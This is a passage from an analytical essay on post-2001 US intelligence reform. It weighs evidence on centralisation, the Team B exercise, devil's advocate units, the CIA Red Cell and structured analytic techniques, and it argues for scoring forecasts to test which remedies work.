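Her count measures resistance to reform but not whether the reforms would have helped, and an agency may be right to ignore a commission's bad recommendation. Even so, her account fits what happened after 2004. The new director's office started a course to give all new analysts a common approach before any one agency's culture took hold. The CIA already had its own, much longer course. By August 2021 more than 8,000 people had graduated from the common course, fewer than 2% of them from the CIA. Even after the new director took charge of the president's daily briefing, analysts outside the CIA usually wrote only about a tenth of its articles.

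Five years into the reform, *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009* (2010), an article in the CIA's journal, said that real change might still come, but only if officials made difficult choices. The military precedent is discouraging. Congress created a Secretary of Defense in 1947 to coordinate the armed services, and nearly forty years later it was still passing laws to make them work together.

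On the office's tenth anniversary, UT News' *Intelligence Reform After 10 Years* (2015) asked whether the government was smarter and the country safer. The former officials Michael Allen and Stephen Slick argued that the office had generally succeeded in integrating the agencies. Rovner and Long (2015), in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?*, were unconvinced. They pointed out that most of al-Qaeda's leaders were dead, in prison or on the run by the time the office opened in April 2005, and that the National Counterterrorism Center, perhaps the most admired part of the reform, grew out of an organisation created more than a year before the law. They thought the extra layer sometimes created friction, and wondered whether a decade of pressure to share information had made it easier for the contractor Edward Snowden to steal so much.

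Rovner and Long thought the biggest change after 2001 was in policy. In the 1990s, politicians and the public took terrorism less seriously than many intelligence officers did. After the attacks, leaders were willing to sacrifice lives and spend money to destroy al-Qaeda. If this is right, the reform tried to fix coordination when the problem was a lack of political will.

Supporters of the reform can point out that nothing like September 11 has happened since, which the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman called a "towering achievement" (quoted in O'Neill, 2026, *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise*). Former officials also thought the country was better equipped to disrupt plots, though still struggling with the costs (interviewed in DiMolfetta, 2026, *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats*).

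The absence of an attack is weaker evidence that the reform worked than it seems. If attacks on that scale would have come on average once every 30 years without any reform, there was a 43% chance of seeing none in the next 25 years. Even a perfect reform would have made this outcome only about 2.3 times as likely. If attacks would have come once every ten years, the chance of seeing none was only 8%, and their absence would be much stronger evidence. But no one knows the rate, and the reform coincided with wars, border controls and better airport security, which may also have prevented attacks.

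Richard Posner, the judge who analysed herding with Luis Garicano, argued in an essay for the Hoover Institution that intelligence cannot be fixed like a broken watch, because the people it studies are hiding what they know. He warned that believing it can be fixed may lead a government to neglect other defences, such as screening visitors and stocking vaccines. He also thought that complaints about excessive caution make officials more cautious, by reminding them what a failure can do to a career.

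Centralisation is an awkward remedy if consensus causes intelligence failures, because it could encourage more agreement. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* observes that people who want the agencies to work more closely together often also want them to avoid groupthink. The cascade model suggests that a central office could help them do both by circulating evidence but not the agencies' conclusions. The 2004 law required someone to ensure that analysts considered alternative views, but nobody measured the agencies' hits and false alarms before and after it, so its effect on their accuracy is untested.

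### Team B

If consensus is the problem, an obvious remedy is to have a rival team assess the same evidence. The CIA tried this in 1976, when its director, George H. W. Bush, approved an exercise in which a "Team A" of government analysts and a "Team B" of academics, retired officers and other outsiders would separately assess Soviet military strength and aims. According to *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006), supporters hoped the contest would produce a more accurate estimate.

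Team A largely repeated the agencies' earlier conclusions. Team B decided that the agencies had consistently understated the Soviet threat. It relied less on evidence of what Moscow could do and more on what its members believed Moscow wanted. For example, it had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system that could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so in secret. The CIA later reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

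Team B also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and forecast that Moscow would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235, less than half that number.

The contest was an unfair test of the idea. Team B's members, who included Richard Pipes, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, were known hard-liners, and several belonged to a group that campaigned against the Soviet threat. Middle-ranking government analysts had to debate famous and experienced advocates, who ridiculed them. Stansfield Turner, a later director of the CIA, thought the analysts had taken more extreme positions in self-defence. Team B's members also leaked secret material to the press before the exercise ended.

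Mitchell, who teaches debating, compares the Team B exercise with a proper debate, in which each side must present its best case, withstand attack, and agree beforehand to accept an outside judge's decision. Team B had no such judge, so the dispute went to newspapers and politicians who could not see most of the evidence. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the exercise created a second channel, but its members all tended to make the same kind of mistake.

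After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon set up a small group modelled on Team B to study links between terrorist organisations and governments. Mitchell says it did so because the White House was dissatisfied with the official assessments of Iraq, which political leaders thought too cautious. Officials could use the group's work to get around the agencies. The CIA had largely resisted pressure to conclude that Iraq and al-Qaeda were allied, so in this case the agencies' consensus was the better judgement, and the competing group weakened the influence of that consensus.

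None of this proves that rival teams do worse in general. The Backfire forecast is one error in one exercise, and a proper comparison would set it beside Team A's forecast for the same year. Wolfowitz argued in 1996 that officials should receive both sides of a serious disagreement, with the evidence for each. That seems sensible, even though his own team's record does little to support it. Prados draws a more favourable lesson from Vietnam, where he credits the State Department's bureau with saving the CIA and others from worse mistakes. The rivals there were professional agencies that had to go on working together, which gave them more reason to be careful.

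### People whose job is to disagree

An agency can also appoint someone to attack its own estimate instead of setting up a rival one. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence created a small unit, often called the devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its officers could challenge the research department without damaging their career prospects because their superiors had asked them to disagree.

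The unit still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023 and did not prevent that surprise, but one failure in fifty years is too little evidence to judge it by. Judging it would require going through its papers and counting how often it was right when the department was wrong, and how often it would have caused a false alarm. Israel has not published such a count.

If an official devil's advocate argues that war is coming every time the department says it is not, readers learn nothing from his disagreement, because he would also disagree in a year of peace. His paper is useful only if it contains a fact or an argument they have missed, and a busy commander may stop reading his papers to check. An analyst who sincerely believes that war is coming gives readers more information by dissenting, provided she does not do so every week.

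The CIA founded its Red Cell the day after the September 11 attacks to question assumptions and imagine unlikely developments. The cell, made up mostly of analysts, began with terrorism and later moved on to most other subjects. Robert Ovelmen, its co-chief after the attacks, co-wrote *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (The Cipher Brief, 2026), which draws lessons from the cell and warns that the United States can no longer wait to be surprised.

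That makes a good case for imagination, but it is hard to judge how well a unit does it. A unit that describes fifty unlikely disasters a year will eventually describe a real one, and it can fairly say that it never meant to predict any of them. Having such a unit also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq, and the Senate committee found that none of them had used a red team to challenge it.

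### Techniques for avoiding bias

After the Iraq failure, the CIA made its analysts take a course in structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to stop people from jumping to conclusions. Other agencies taught them too. The best known is Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

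Requiring analysts to consider alternatives before choosing sounds like a way to counter an accepted view. But Mandel and Tetlock complain that agencies adopted such techniques because influential professionals recommended them and nobody wanted to fall behind, so the techniques may have spread partly through conformity.

In 2010, when people suggested testing the method experimentally, Heuer doubted that this was necessary. He asked whether common sense wasn't enough to show that starting from several hypotheses is better than starting from one. He said he would be inclined to ignore the results of any test that didn't reproduce exactly how analysts use the method.

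One problem is that "consistent" can mean several things. Some analysts may ask how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and others how likely the explanation is given the evidence. Even analysts who agree on the meaning can lose information. An analyst might mark a report of troops massing on a border as consistent with both an exercise and an invasion, and conclude that it is useless. Suppose such a report is 95% likely before an invasion and 50% likely before an exercise. Five such independent reports would raise the chance of invasion from 5% to about 57%, but the table would show five rows that favour neither explanation.

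Mandel and Tetlock describe a test on real analysts. Some were trained in the method and had to use it on a probability problem, while others from the same group worked however they liked. The trained analysts were more likely to contradict themselves by giving an event a different probability from the total for the cases that make it up. For example, someone might put the chance of an attack at 30%, but the chance of an attack by land at 25% and by sea at 20%. If any attack must come by land or by sea, and not both, those two figures should add up to 30%, not 45%.

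This was one task, and an analyst can be slightly inconsistent and still roughly right. The techniques might also have benefits that no such test would detect, such as making it easier for a junior analyst to raise an unpopular explanation. But that benefit is a guess, and no test has shown that agencies using the techniques catch more threats for the same number of false alarms.

Training people to avoid a bias can also produce the opposite one. Mandel and Tetlock worry that constant warnings about overconfidence will make analysts underconfident, as the Canadian analysts already were. This would change how readily analysts warn without making them better at telling real threats from false ones. They also think agencies pay too little attention to inconsistency, such as when two analysts read the same evidence differently or one analyst reads it differently on different days.

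Their alternative is to work on the judgements after analysts have made them. An agency could average several independent probability estimates so that errors partly cancel out, adjust them to remove contradictions, and correct any consistent over- or underconfidence. In the same experiment, adjusting the analysts' answers and then combining them made them substantially more accurate. Statistical combination uses everybody's opinion but, unlike coordination, gives nobody a veto, though it cannot help if all the analysts trust the same fabricator.

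### Scoring as a reform

Mandel and Tetlock also want agencies to monitor the accuracy of their work routinely. Both have spent much of their careers scoring forecasts, so they have a stake in this recommendation. But it is hard to see how an agency could choose among the other remedies without such monitoring, because scores show whether it warns too often or too rarely.

An agency could use probability estimates to test whether coordination improves analysis. Before a draft went to other offices, each analyst would privately write down a probability for every main judgement. After the last meeting, the participants would write down the probability they thought the agreed text expressed. Someone outside the process would record what happened and compare the accuracy of the average early and late probabilities. If review and negotiation add information, the late figures should be more accurate.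 If they mainly protect people from blame, the late figures should be closer to 50%, or to last year's judgement, and no more accurate.

The test would not take long for ordinary forecasts. If coordination changed the Brier score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in that change across forecasts, about 440 forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Canadian division produced that many scorable forecasts in about two years.

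It is much harder to test whether a new arrangement helps analysts foresee more surprise attacks than the old one did. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share foreseen, researchers would need nearly 40 attacks under each arrangement. No country suffers that many in a generation. An agency could test its methods on ordinary forecasts instead, but it would be assuming that an organisation good at those is also good at foreseeing surprises, which nobody has checked.
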